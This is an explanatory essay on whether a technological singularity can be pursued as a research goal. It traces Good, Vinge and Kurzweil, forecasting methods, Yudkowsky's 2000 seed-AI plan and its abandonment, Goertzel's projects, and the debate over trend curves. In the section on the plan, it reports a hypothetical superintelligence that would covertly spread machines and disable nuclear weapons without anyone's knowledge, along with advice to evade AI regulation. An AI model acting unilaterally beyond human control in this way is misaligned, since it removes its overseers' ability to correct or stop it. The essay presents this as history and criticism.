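# Can a technological singularity be a research goal rather than a forecast?

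## What is a technological singularity, and how does aiming at one differ from forecasting one?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, usually through machines smarter than people, changes human affairs faster or more deeply than people can follow. Mathematicians raised the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, science-fiction writers took it up, and philosophers, futurists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have argued about it since. They have mostly written predictions about whether a singularity will come, how, and in which decade. Some people have gone further and treated it as a goal to pursue, often adding that it is bound to come anyway and that anyone who understood this would work towards it.

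### Where the idea comes from

The earliest statement that later writers cite is in Ulam's (1958) obituary, *John von Neumann*. Ulam recalled a conversation with his fellow mathematician about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as before. Ulam did not mention intelligent machines or give a date, and his wording leaves it unclear which of them chose the term.

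The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

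Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, introduced the term "singularity" to a wide readership in a 1983 magazine article, where he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, past which nobody can see. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected that arrival between 2005 and 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which describes a coming period of change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil dated it to about 2045 by extending long-run trends in technology, and he kept that date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

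### Three senses of the word

These writers do not all mean the same thing by "singularity". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's division of them into three schools, and this division fits the texts fairly well.

Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean *accelerating change*, in which technology improves ever faster until life differs in kind from what it was before. Von Neumann's remark also fits this sense as Vinge reads it, because Vinge thought von Neumann had normal progress in mind, not the creation of superhuman minds. Kurzweil does expect machines smarter than people, but his definition does not require them. A civilisation of ordinary humans with better and better tools could in principle meet it.

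Vinge saw the singularity mainly as *a limit to prediction*, a point where "our old models must be discarded". He came to this view partly through writing "hard" science fiction, whose writers try to work out in detail what technology may do. He reported that more and more of them felt an opaque wall across the future, and that the wall was getting closer. His explanation was that superhuman minds would be to people roughly what people are to other animals. Superhuman intelligence is therefore the specific cause of Vinge's limit. Without it, he thought, the world would get a glut of technical riches but no singularity.

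Good's sense is the *intelligence explosion*, the process in which a machine able to design better machines starts a series of ever more capable successors. Chalmers treats this as the core meaning. He separates it from a very strict one in which speed and intelligence go to infinity, and the arithmetic behind the strict version is short. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and suppose machines now do the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

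$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4$$

An infinite number of speed doublings fits into four years. Chalmers grants that physics rules this out, since energy is finite and signals can't travel faster than light. He also points out that this "speed explosion" is logically independent of an intelligence explosion, because machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse.

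Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded after several years of conferences and an edited volume that all careful accounts of the singularity share three features: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Eden also reports that the accounts differ on whether it would take a few hours or decades, and on whether the superior intelligence would be in machines or in people amplified by technology. Vinge allowed for both machines and amplified people, along with computer networks that "wake up" and biological improvement of the brain. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden discusses, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, denying that the next step would be a sharper break than earlier ones in cosmic history. A forecast of "the singularity" could therefore come true in one sense and fail in another.

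### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ over which people and which tasks. Chalmers, who does not use the term AGI, defines human-level AI as AI with the intelligence of an average human. His next level, AI+, is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.

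A superintelligence is a system far more capable than any person in nearly every intellectual field. Chalmers roughly defines "far" as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Nobody has a scale for measuring this distance, and Chalmers says his argument assumes, for simplicity, that such a measure exists.

Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system makes its successors better at improving their own successors. If a program helps engineers write software faster, the process is recursive only when the program's next version is also better at producing the version after it. Even then, an explosion in ability need not follow. If the first round of improvement raised ability by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5% and so on, ability would level off about 21% above where it started.

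The three terms are easy to confuse because Good's argument involves all of them at once. His machine surpasses everyone at everything, including machine design. But AGI is not strictly necessary for recursive self-improvement, since a machine that was outstanding at AI research and mediocre at most other things might start the process. On the weaker definitions, AGI is not enough either, because most people of average intelligence cannot design an AI system, and a machine that only matched them could not improve itself this way.

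### Forecasts, goals and plans

Whether a forecast is right depends on what happens. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast could still prove right. He also wrote that if it failed, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up".

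A person can forecast a singularity without wanting one. Vinge said he would be more comfortable watching the events he predicted from a thousand years away. Von Neumann is a clearer example, because he forecast disasters that he was plainly not aiming for. Ulam recalled that his friend had foreseen the political events leading to the Second World War with amazing accuracy, and that after the war he thought another calamity extremely likely and almost immediate, which "proved fortunately wrong".

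A goal, unlike a forecast, is judged by whether it is worth pursuing and whether anyone can pursue it. Evidence that an event is coming does not show that it is worth pursuing. It also does not show that anyone can pursue it, because the event may have causes that no one can control. A plan for reaching the goal is judged separately, by whether its steps lead there, because a worthwhile and reachable goal can still have a hopeless plan.

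People who study technology for governments and armies have long worked with a version of this contrast. Hetman's *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 report for NATO's aerospace research group, starts from two basic attitudes to the future, which are to foresee the course of events or to bend it towards some desirable state of affairs. Hetman credits the usual names for the two kinds of method, exploratory and normative, to the Austrian systems theorist Erich Jantsch, who surveyed the field for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in *Technological forecasting in perspective* (1967). Exploratory forecasting works forwards from the present, using current trends to predict where a technology will be in, say, twenty years. Normative forecasting starts from a future that somebody wants and works backwards, identifying what each step requires until it reaches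 something people can begin today.

The Moon landing shows how aiming at an outcome differs from forecasting it. An exploratory forecaster in 1961 might have plotted the weight that American rockets could lift into orbit, extended the curve, and read off the year in which a rocket could carry a crew to the Moon. President Kennedy instead set the goal of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him safely home before the decade was out, and engineers at the American space agency NASA worked backward from it. The crew needed a craft that could land and take off again. That craft could be light if the main ship stayed in orbit around the Moon, but then the two would have to meet and dock there. So astronauts had to learn to dock closer to home first, and the crew of Gemini 8 did so in orbit around the Earth in 1966. NASA could check each step. If docking had proved impossible, the planners would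 have known that part of the plan had failed years before anyone tried to land.

The forecast, the goal and the plan could each have failed independently. The trend in rocket power might have pointed to a landing in 1975. Many Americans thought the money would be better spent elsewhere, and no rocket test could have proved them wrong. With the same goal, NASA could have chosen a different plan, such as flying a single enormous ship straight to the lunar surface, and missed the date.

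Hetman adds two warnings that apply to singularities. First, people make forecasts to inform later decisions, and their reactions can make a forecast self-fulfilling or self-defeating, so in practice predicting the future is not cleanly separate from changing it. Second, he thought that planning around a single image of the future tends to become rigid and end up merely projecting the present trends that are easiest to identify. A planner who starts by working backwards from a goal may therefore still end up extrapolating current trends.

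Vinge's essay forecasts the singularity and also partly treats it as a goal. He bases his date on exploratory reasoning about the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also lists projects that would "advance us toward the Singularity" by amplifying human intelligence: teams of a person and a computer in chess tournaments, software that makes a group of people smarter than its members, and links between nerves and silicon. Listing these projects was a step from forecast towards goal, and he had mixed feelings about it because he had hoped to find amplification clearly safer than AI but could not say that it was. The list is not yet a plan, because the projects are in no order and none has a result from which an observer could judge how far off the singularity still was.

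Working backwards also requires a description of the end state, and the three senses of singularity differ in this respect. "A crew on the Moon" is a state that anyone can recognise. A limit to prediction is an odd end state to reason back from, because by definition nobody can describe what lies beyond it. Accelerating change is a property of a whole civilisation. Hetman reproduces a ladder of levels at which a forecast may aim, from new knowledge through a laboratory demonstration, a full-scale prototype, first use and wide adoption to the social and economic consequences. Kurzweil's singularity is near the top, among the consequences. Research projects usually aim lower, and of the three senses only the intelligence explosion begins there, with a machine that somebody might build and test.

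### The argument for working towards a singularity

The case for treating a singularity as a research goal runs together claims of all these kinds. Written out, it has four premises.

1. **A technological singularity is inevitable.** This is a forecast, and it comes in two strengths. Strict inevitability means that the event will come whatever anyone does. Conditional inevitability means that it will come so long as stated conditions hold, such as continued research. Chalmers defends only the conditional kind: superintelligence will come, probably within centuries, "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, lack of motivation and deliberate prevention. Vinge went further and held that if a singularity can happen, it will, because competition would defeat any ban.

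2. **Whoever sees that it is inevitable has reason to work on it.** This concerns what people ought to do, and no trend line can establish it alone. It also needs "work on it" to mean more than preparing for the event, as a town prepares for a flood.

3. **Awareness will therefore redirect effort.** Here the argument returns to forecasting, but now the forecast is about people. It holds only if those who come to believe in a singularity accept that they have the reason, and then act on it in preference to everything else that competes for their time and money. Yudkowsky's usage of 2000 marks the gap: he kept the name "Singularitarian" for someone who works to bring a singularity about, not for everyone who expects one.

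4. **The work can be organised as research.** A research programme is organised work towards a stated result, with sub-problems, tests of progress and a way to tell failure from delay. Its milestones are intermediate results, stated in advance, that an outsider could check.

If all four premises hold, a singularity is a possible research goal and one that will attract more people as they come to understand it. The fourth premise might be true even if the first is false, since NASA could organise a Moon landing as research although nobody in 1961 thought that one had to happen. The argument also works only if "singularity" means the same thing throughout. Kurzweil's evidence concerns accelerating change, while a laboratory could at most organise work towards an intelligence explosion. Someone who accepts that a singularity is inevitable because of Kurzweil's trends, and then pictures Good's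 machine as the research goal, has not yet shown that the two are the same singularity.

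## What happened when people first planned for one?

Vinge listed projects for amplifying human intelligence partly because he thought this was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman minds than AI, since it could build on minds that already work. Making an AI would mean first figuring out what a mind is and then building a machine that is all of that. Many of his projects suited an ordinary computer science department of 1993. They included decision-support software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving it, and ways of reaching a network without sitting at a desk. Others needed neuroscience. He thought a direct link to the brain carrying only 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who otherwise had to work through menus. The most speculative project was to give the developing brains of animal embryos access to simulated neural structures.

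Parts of the list came true. Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a match in 1998 in which both players consulted computers, and mobile phones later gave people a network connection almost anywhere. But Vinge's forecast did not depend on any of the listed projects succeeding. He kept his original range of 2005 to 2030 in *The Technological Singularity* (2010), the notes for a talk.

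Yudkowsky made the first attempt at a complete plan when he was twenty. In a June 1999 mailing-list message, *EXTRO4: Timeline to 2020 Project*, he wrote that he had begun to map a path from the existing software industry to a self-improving AI. He added that the whole difference between a futurist and a Singularitarian was that the Singularitarian sees goals where the futurist sees possibilities. He announced the plan on 1 January 2000 in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, with a target date of 2010 if work started soon.

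### The goal and its deadline

Yudkowsky (2000) called *The Plan to Singularity* an "interventionist timeline", meaning that it described how to change the future rather than projecting its course. He wanted someone to build a superhuman AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He estimated that it would have to be built by then to arrive before more destructive technologies, but he did not think either year was the most likely date for this.

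He gave two definitions of the singularity. The older one was the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He planned around the other, which was the existence of at least one "transhuman", a mind beyond the human level, with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step into the future. This is much easier to plan for than a limit to prediction, because it describes something the mind can do. He defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System and so ruled out a singularity for good, and he counted a war with billions of deaths as at least a partial failure. His definition of success includes the mind's power but not what the mind would want to do with it, and this omission later mattered a great deal.

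The catastrophe he feared was a war fought with molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He expected armies to develop it at full speed and use it for blackmail or attack. He compared technologies by their "Current Rate No Singularity" date, which is when each would arrive if progress continued at its present pace and no rival technology came first. He put nanotechnology at 2010 or earlier, AI at 2020, and uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, at 2040. To come before nanotechnology, AI had to arrive about ten years early. He thought that was possible because AI was easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up. Uploading had to arrive thirty years early, which he considered basically impossible.

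The goal's deadline came from a weak forecast. Yudkowsky described the dates as his best guesses. He had started from a published prediction by Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized nanotechnology, and moved it forward after reports of new breakthroughs and investment. The kind of nanotechnology he feared did not arrive by 2010, or for many years afterward. In a comment on his 2008 essay *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky recalled that he had noticed nanotechnology before engineered plagues and had not thought nuclear or robotic weapons likely to kill everyone, which explains why one technology set the timetable for the whole plan.

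Yudkowsky thought a singularity was inevitable only if intelligence survived in the Solar System, in which case someone would write an AI sooner or later. He projected that without intervention, nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world. The purpose of his plan was to make sure that intelligence survived.

He also wrote down a rule for choosing between actions. For each action *A*, the planner estimates the probability of every possible future *F*, multiplies it by how good that future would be, *G*(*F*), and adds up the results:

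$$V(A) = \sum_F P(F \mid A)\, G(F)$$

In Yudkowsky's example, one action has a 30% chance of leading to nanowar and a 50% chance of leading to a singularity. Another has a 20% chance of leading to nanowar and a 45% chance of leading to a singularity. The choice depends on the value of each future, which he did not give. Suppose that a singularity is worth 1, nanowar is worth 0, and a future with neither is worth *v*. The riskier action then has an expected value of 0.50 + 0.20*v* and the safer one 0.45 + 0.35*v*, so the safer action is better whenever *v* is more than a third. Yudkowsky thought that a future with neither could not last long, because life as we know it would end either in destruction or in the invention of better minds. That is a reason to set *v* low and accept more risk. He admitted that he had never done the arithmetic for real decisions and had relied on rough orders of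 magnitude.

### From a programming language to a seed AI

Yudkowsky planned the technical work backwards from its end point, a method Hetman calls normative forecasting. The end point was a seed AI, a program that starts below human level but can redesign itself to become more capable, which he had already described in a 1998 document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. He looked for technologies that would make a seed AI easier to build, then for earlier ones that would make those easier to build. The finished plan has fourteen stages, which centre on a programming language, an AI architecture, a self-optimizing compiler and the seed AI.

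The language was called Flare, and its programs would be written in XML, a text format that lets anyone label any part of a document. Other software could use the labels to record what each part of a program was for. Yudkowsky thought Flare was the easiest of the projects and one he could hand over to somebody else. But he had half a megabyte of notes and no finished design, and he accused himself of "aggravated vaporware", meaning that he was advertising software that did not exist.

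Programmers would extend Aicore, the AI architecture, with modules that each covered one subject, such as chess or a company's cash flow. A module would let the AI represent the subject, notice simple facts about it, understand how those facts related to a goal, and invent a design that served the goal. Yudkowsky hoped the first version would match or outperform Eurisko, an earlier program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had produced promising results in areas from game-playing to chip design.

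He did not think that one team had the resources to write a whole mind, so the plan relied on an industry doing most of the work. The core of Aicore would be open source, like the operating system Linux, so anyone could use and improve its code. Aicore would first help programmers find bugs and finish projects sooner. By his figure, computing accounted for about half of American capital spending at the time, so even a modest saving would give companies a strong reason to adopt Aicore. They would then improve it for their own purposes, and the seed AI project could use the improvements.

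Tools that find bugs, translate between programming languages and write code from plain instructions did become common about two decades after the plan. Yudkowsky was right about the market for them but wrong about how people would make them. They came from large neural networks trained on enormous quantities of text and code, whereas he had expected progress to require a great deal of brilliant original design. He had rejected the idea that AI was a matter of "a few simple principles and a lot of knowledge" or of simple principles and hardware. He was writing about seed AI, however, and nobody had built one with either method when those tools appeared.

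Yudkowsky expected that Flare and Aicore, after some years of shared work, would produce a self-optimizing compiler. He credited the idea to Dan Clemmensen, another Singularitarian. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions a processor can run. If Aicore could understand both the code and the instructions, it could rewrite any program, including itself, to run faster.

Yudkowsky did not expect an intelligence explosion to start at this stage, and there is a simple reason to agree with him. When an ordinary optimizing compiler compiles its own source code, the new copy runs faster but translates programs in exactly the same way, so a second round gains nothing. To keep improving, the system has to find better methods of optimization, and speed alone does not supply them. Yudkowsky expected this stage, and the more flexible version of Aicore that followed it, to yield a superbly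 optimized design with a few new tricks but still without "a fundamental spark of creativity".

The seed AI, which he named Elisson, was supposed to have that spark, but his only instruction for the missing creativity was to add it. Its builders would explain every part of its design and the reasons for it, and give it better thinking as a goal. Yudkowsky argued that once a program fully understood itself, inventing improvements was only a short step further. He reasoned that a search through every possible design would find them in theory, so a mind that understood searching should be able to find them in practice. This is the weakest step in the plan, because the number of possible designs is far too large to search, and knowing how searches work does not tell anyone where the good designs are.

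Yudkowsky expected the rest to happen quickly after that. When Elisson showed promise, the team would quietly rent the best available supercomputer for a few days. He thought the AI would go from well below human intelligence to well above it without stopping in between, and would then develop nanotechnology, probably within days, using equipment in a small laboratory. Its machines would spread across the world and disable nuclear weapons before anyone knew the machines existed.

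He also prepared for failure. If nanotechnology came first, he planned to have designs ready for survival stations in space and for a cruder seed AI that could use nanotechnological computers to make up for its lack of intelligence. He also considered storing knowledge about AI where it might survive a nuclear war, so that the survivors could do better next time.

### What the plan needed

Yudkowsky called all his development times wild guesses. He hoped to release Flare Zero, a cut-down first version, to the public within six months to a year of handing over the design. He guessed that a first version of Aicore that did something impressive would take two to three years, and a version ready for business use about one year more. He did not expect a substantial group of users for at least four years. With 2010 as the target, that left six years for everything from the AI industry to the superhuman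 mind. He thought it pointless to schedule those stages, because the early work would change any plans for them.

The resulting timetable covered the parts most like ordinary software development and left out the research on which the goal depended. The omission made some sense, because a planner who doesn't know how to do something can't say how long it will take.

Yudkowsky guessed that about $100,000 would start the work, with $300,000 available to keep it going for at least three years. That would pay for one programmer to work on Flare and for himself to work on Aicore. With $100 million to $1 billion, he wrote, the organisation "should definitely be able to make it to the Singularity". He expected the money to come first from private foundations and later from Silicon Valley millionaires, whom he hoped to win over.

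He also thought about who would decide to switch on the seed AI. His "nightmare scenario" was a board of wealthy supporters who had liked the idea of a singularity but lost their nerve at the last minute or started to meddle with the design. He wanted the engineers to make these decisions, and proposed contracts that would let them leave and take the code with them. In case governments interfered too, he advised Singularitarians to oppose regulation of AI, to evade it if it passed, and to be ready to move the project abroad or run it anonymously.

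### Activists instead of believers

*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a companion text with the same date as the announcement, restricted the name "Singularitarian" to people who act. Someone else's older definition had covered anyone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity. Yudkowsky gave activism rough ratings of 25% for helping when an opportunity turns up, 50% for looking for opportunities and 80% for planning and creating them. He conceded that many Singularitarians were less active than they wished, and that their activism might consist of waiting for something to do.

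Yudkowsky also excluded destiny from his definition of a singularity. He wrote that destiny is something that will happen whatever people do, whereas a singularity would be a natural event that happens because people make it happen. Those who privately believed that it was humanity's inevitable destiny could still take part, but he asked them to keep quiet about it. He did not recruit people by telling them that success was certain.

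The *Principles* claims, less convincingly, that people's beliefs about the nature of the singularity should make little difference to what they do. Yudkowsky thought that someone who expected very fast economic growth and someone who expected the whole planet to become computing machinery should divide their efforts in about the same way. His own plan makes this hard to believe, because a person who only wanted faster growth could support cheaper energy or better schools and would have no special reason to pay for a seed AI.

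### What became of the stages

Yudkowsky and his supporters founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, which was the plan's first organisational milestone. Almost at once he began to abandon the rest of the plan. In a note added to the top of *The Plan to Singularity*, which he last modified in April 2001, he wrote that much of the document was obsolete. He said that an AI industry might be unnecessary, that the institute no longer intended to develop its AI as open source, and that a private team would build the seed AI in three stages. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case seed AI proved harder than he now believed.

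He explained the change in a mailing-list message of January 2001, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*. He had stopped imagining the whole human race one distant day pooling its computers and expertise, because he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. Samantha Atkins, another list member, asked where he had written this up, and where the development, funding and staffing plans were. In the same discussion, a message that appears to be his gives 2020 as the far end of the range and calls 2025 ridiculously far beyond the expected date. A year earlier he had insisted that his target was not a prediction, but by this time it was hard to tell his target from a prediction.

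The new approach was also harder for outsiders to check. Under the old plan, strangers would have been able to download Flare and see whether it worked, and companies would have used Aicore only if it saved them money. A private team would face neither test. In August 2001, *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gave the first two milestones for seed AI as getting the parts to work in isolation and then getting them to work together to produce a single "choreographed thought", meaning one that the programmers had worked out beforehand and set up all the machinery to produce. Success would have shown that the parts fitted together, but not that the system could think of anything its programmers hadn't.

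The institute launched Flare, a programming language, in 2001. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists it among the projects intended to help create a superhuman AI. The institute later dropped Flare unfinished, and no version of Aicore followed.

| Stage of the plan | What an outsider could check | Planned timing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute | Whether the organisation existed | At the start | Founded in July 2000 |
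| Flare | Whether programmers could use the language | First release in six to twelve months | The institute launched the project in 2001 and dropped it |
| Aicore One | Whether it matched Eurisko | Two to three years, plus one for a business version | No release |
| AI industry | Whether companies used Aicore | From about the fourth year | None formed around Aicore |
| Self-optimizing compiler | Whether the system rewrote and sped up its own code | No date | Not reached |
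| Seed AI | No test, only the team's judgement that it could go all the way | No date | Not built |
| Transhuman able to prevent catastrophe | Whether it had that power | 2010, preferably 2005 | Not reached |

The plan's easy stages failed first. Yudkowsky himself described Flare as a conventional project, and it failed partly because he lost interest in the strategy it was part of. The plan never got far enough to test whether a seed AI is possible, so Flare's failure is poor evidence on that question.

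### From building one to stopping it

Yudkowsky gave up the plan but not AI. His view of what a superintelligence would do changed first. In *Raised in Technophilia* he describes a childhood picture of history with scientists and engineers on one side and the people who feared their inventions on the other. He started his work "allergized" against anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits, and suspected such people of wanting applause or regulation. By 2000 he took the risks of nanotechnology seriously, but he still saw AI as the solution.

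Yudkowsky had given some thought to the danger of AI, and the plan called for a safe goal system in the later versions of Aicore, with almost all the precautions that a real AI would need. But he had once been sure that a superintelligent mind would also be super-ethical. In the April 2001 revision of the *Principles*, he wrote that this was probably true, but that he did not know whether such ethics would take the form of kindness and love. He considered a future in which superintelligences broke people up for spare atoms, and wrote that they might be right to do so.

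Two months later, Yudkowsky (2001) treated benevolence as an engineering problem in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He proposed design features meant to produce a benevolent AI and analysed how an AI's psychology would differ from a person's. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, carried the news of the Singularity Institute's charitable status in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. In the announcement, Yudkowsky mentioned that the Singularity Institute, which was trying to build an AI itself, was also beginning to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects.

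The sharper break came in late 2002, when Yudkowsky looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and realised what they would have meant, as he recalls in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). He did not let himself cry out that he had almost destroyed the world, because he considered that reaction a trap. On his website he later called everything he had written in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete" and told readers to forget the word "singularity", because it had picked up too many other meanings. The research he described there was a formal theory of how a mind could precisely and predictably modify itself, including the part that does the modifying.

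The change of view meant that Yudkowsky could keep his old rule for choosing between actions, and his belief that AI was coming, and still end up opposing what he had once tried to hasten. The earlier calculation gave every singularity a value of 1. If a singularity instead turns out well only with probability *q*, and is otherwise as bad as nanowar, the riskier action scores 0.50*q* + 0.20*v* and the safer one scores 0.45*q* + 0.35*v*. The safer action is better whenever *v* is more than *q*/3. If *q* is 1, the threshold is one third, as before. If *q* is 0.1, it falls to one thirtieth, so almost any value placed on ordinary human survival is enough to make the safer action better.

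The institute took much longer to reach that position. In its *Strategic Plan* (2011), the Singularity Institute described itself as a leader in studying the impact of advanced AI, and it ran an annual conference with about a thousand attendees. It changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a participant defended technical work on Friendly AI by arguing that nobody else would do it, and added that some strategic insights would come only from trying to build the systems. At that stage the institute's goal was still a singularity, but only one produced by safely designed AI.

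MIRI later concluded that research on safe designs was progressing too slowly, and began campaigning for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Yudkowsky, who had once planned to move his project overseas if legislators banned it, now wants a worldwide ban. In September 2025 he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they want governments to prevent it.

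Yudkowsky came to fear a singularity as a research goal because he thought other people might reach it, so his reversal does not show that the goal is impossible. His record is still a reason for care about both his earlier and later views. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, gives evidence that Yudkowsky made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. The 2010 deadline fits this pattern. Garfinkel later wrote that he would either drop his overall claim about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly. Yudkowsky's record does not refute the argument of the 2025 book, but it is a reason to judge that argument without relying on his confidence.

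### Goertzel's ten years

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel kept pursuing the goal that Yudkowsky came to fear. In a 2006 talk, *Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)*, he argued that a serious, well-funded effort could produce AGI within about a decade and steer the result towards something good for people. The system he had in mind was Novamente, his company's program, which would control characters in simulated worlds and learn from experience there, somewhat as a young child does. In 2008 he moved much of the work into an open-source project called OpenCog.

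Goertzel and a colleague proposed to measure progress by the stages of child development that the psychologist Jean Piaget had described, from handling objects to reasoning about abstractions, and added a stage in which the system could modify itself deeply. This gave Goertzel milestones that Yudkowsky's seed AI lacked, and an outsider could at least test whether a program had reached the early ones. In practice the work led to virtual pets that learned simple tricks, and neither Novamente nor OpenCog had produced a human-level system by 2016.

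Goertzel, who had served as the Singularity Institute's director of research, also disagreed with it about the danger. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he accepted that advanced AGI carried risks but rejected the claim that anyone who built one without a provably Friendly design would probably bring about disaster. He complained that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for this claim, so he had to construct one himself.

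Goertzel's ten-year estimate is hard to score because it depended on people really, really trying. He never received funding on the scale he had called for, so he could maintain that nobody had. Unlike Yudkowsky's plan, which had fixed dates and visibly missed them, Goertzel's ten-year period could restart whenever the money arrived. In 2014 he published a collection of essays under almost the same title, still promising a singularity in ten years.

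## Do trends in technology make it inevitable?

Yudkowsky asked supporters who thought a singularity was humanity's destiny to keep quiet about it. Other writers have argued publicly that it is inevitable. Their best-known argument is that machines have improved faster and faster for more than a century, so they will go on to surpass us. How much this record can prove depends on which kind of inevitability the writer means.

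Claims that a singularity is inevitable can be strict or conditional. The solar eclipse of 2 August 2027 is strictly inevitable, because nobody can prevent it. A pan of water on a lit stove will boil only if nobody turns off the gas, so its boiling is conditionally inevitable. Someone who claims that a singularity is strictly inevitable has to show that it would come even if every company and government gave up AI research. The conditional claim is easier to defend, but it is informative only if the condition is specific, such as "if research continues". Saying that a singularity will come "unless something prevents it" is uninformative, because the same is true of any event, including ones that never happen.

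The philosopher Nick Bostrom conjectured in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless efforts to develop science and technology effectively cease. This technological completion conjecture gives no date, and it covers broad capabilities, such as travelling faster than sound, rather than particular devices. It also doesn't imply that people will keep the capabilities they obtain. Airlines carried passengers faster than sound between 1976 and 2003, and none has done so since.

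Bostrom saw two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to develop. Or research might continue forever without anyone developing that particular technology. Applying the conjecture to a singularity also means assuming that superintelligence is possible and that research will continue. Bostrom thought both likely but, as Fisher and Severini (2025) note in *Making AI Inevitable*, he did not think anyone could guarantee either.

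### One curve after another

Kurzweil (2001) made a bolder claim, with rates and dates. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* treats technology as a form of evolution in which engineers use each generation of tools to make the next, so the rate of progress rises. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more money and effort into it, which raises the rate again. Any single method gives exponential growth only until its potential is exhausted. In Kurzweil's account, a new method then takes over with a steeper curve, so overall growth continues.

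Kurzweil's main evidence was computing. Engineers had built calculating machines from mechanical parts, then relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, so the shrinking of transistors known as Moore's law was the fifth method. He plotted 49 machines by the computing speed that $1,000 would buy. This figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and another method to replace it.

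He then extended the pattern from computing to progress in general, whose rate he thought was doubling every decade. Suppose we count in years of progress at the pace of 2000 and give each decade its doubled rate. The first decade of the century then brings 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the tenth 10,240:

$$10 \times (2 + 4 + 8 + \dots + 1024) = 20{,}460$$

This matches his prediction of about twenty thousand years of progress in one century. The same calculation gives his other prediction, a hundred years of progress in the first 25 years. That period is now over, but the prediction can't be checked because nobody has defined how to measure a year of progress.

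*Review of Kurzweil The Singularity Is Near* objects that plenty of technologies have broken Kurzweil's law and that he does not mention them, such as airliners, which cruise no faster today than they did in the 1960s. A trend can also continue without having the effects people expected. In the 1960s, *Time* extrapolated from rising productivity that Americans would eventually receive $30,000 to $40,000 a year, in 1966 money, without having to work. Productivity did keep rising exponentially, as The Kurzweil Library's *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* points out, but the payments never came. Suggested reasons include public rejection of nuclear energy, growing inequality, and a work ethic built into law and habit. This is a problem for anyone who defines a singularity by its effects on human affairs, because those effects depend on much more than the machines.

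### Where is the ceiling?

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis thinks the exponential is simply the wrong curve. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argued that natural growth follows an S-curve, because its rate depends both on how much growth has already happened and on how much room is left:

$$X(t) = \frac{M}{1 + e^{-\alpha(t - t_0)}}$$

Here *M* is the ceiling, *t*₀ is the time when growth reaches half the ceiling, and *α* sets the steepness. Far below its ceiling, an S-curve looks like an exponential. Modis calculated that the two differ by 15% once the S-curve has reached about 13% of its ceiling. If a forecaster first notices the difference at that point, the ceiling is only about seven times the current level.

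Kurzweil agrees that single technologies follow S-curves and that the overall exponential growth must eventually slow, but he expects it to slow only after the singularity. Modis answers that a series of S-curves forms part of a larger S-curve, which also levels off. So they disagree about how high the larger curve's ceiling is, and data from early in the process can't settle that. For example, when Modis fitted an S-curve to world population in the twentieth century, it levelled off below ten billion. Fitting one to the two thousand years since the time of Christ gave a ceiling of 1,750 billion, with an uncertainty of up to 75% either way.

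Internet use was a cleaner test of Modis's method. In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) declared the boom years over, with 68% of Americans online and 8% of people outside the United States and Europe. In the 2012 chapter, he wrote that American use had reached its ceiling at 72%. He put use outside the United States and the European Union at 18% and expected it to level off at 33% in ten years.

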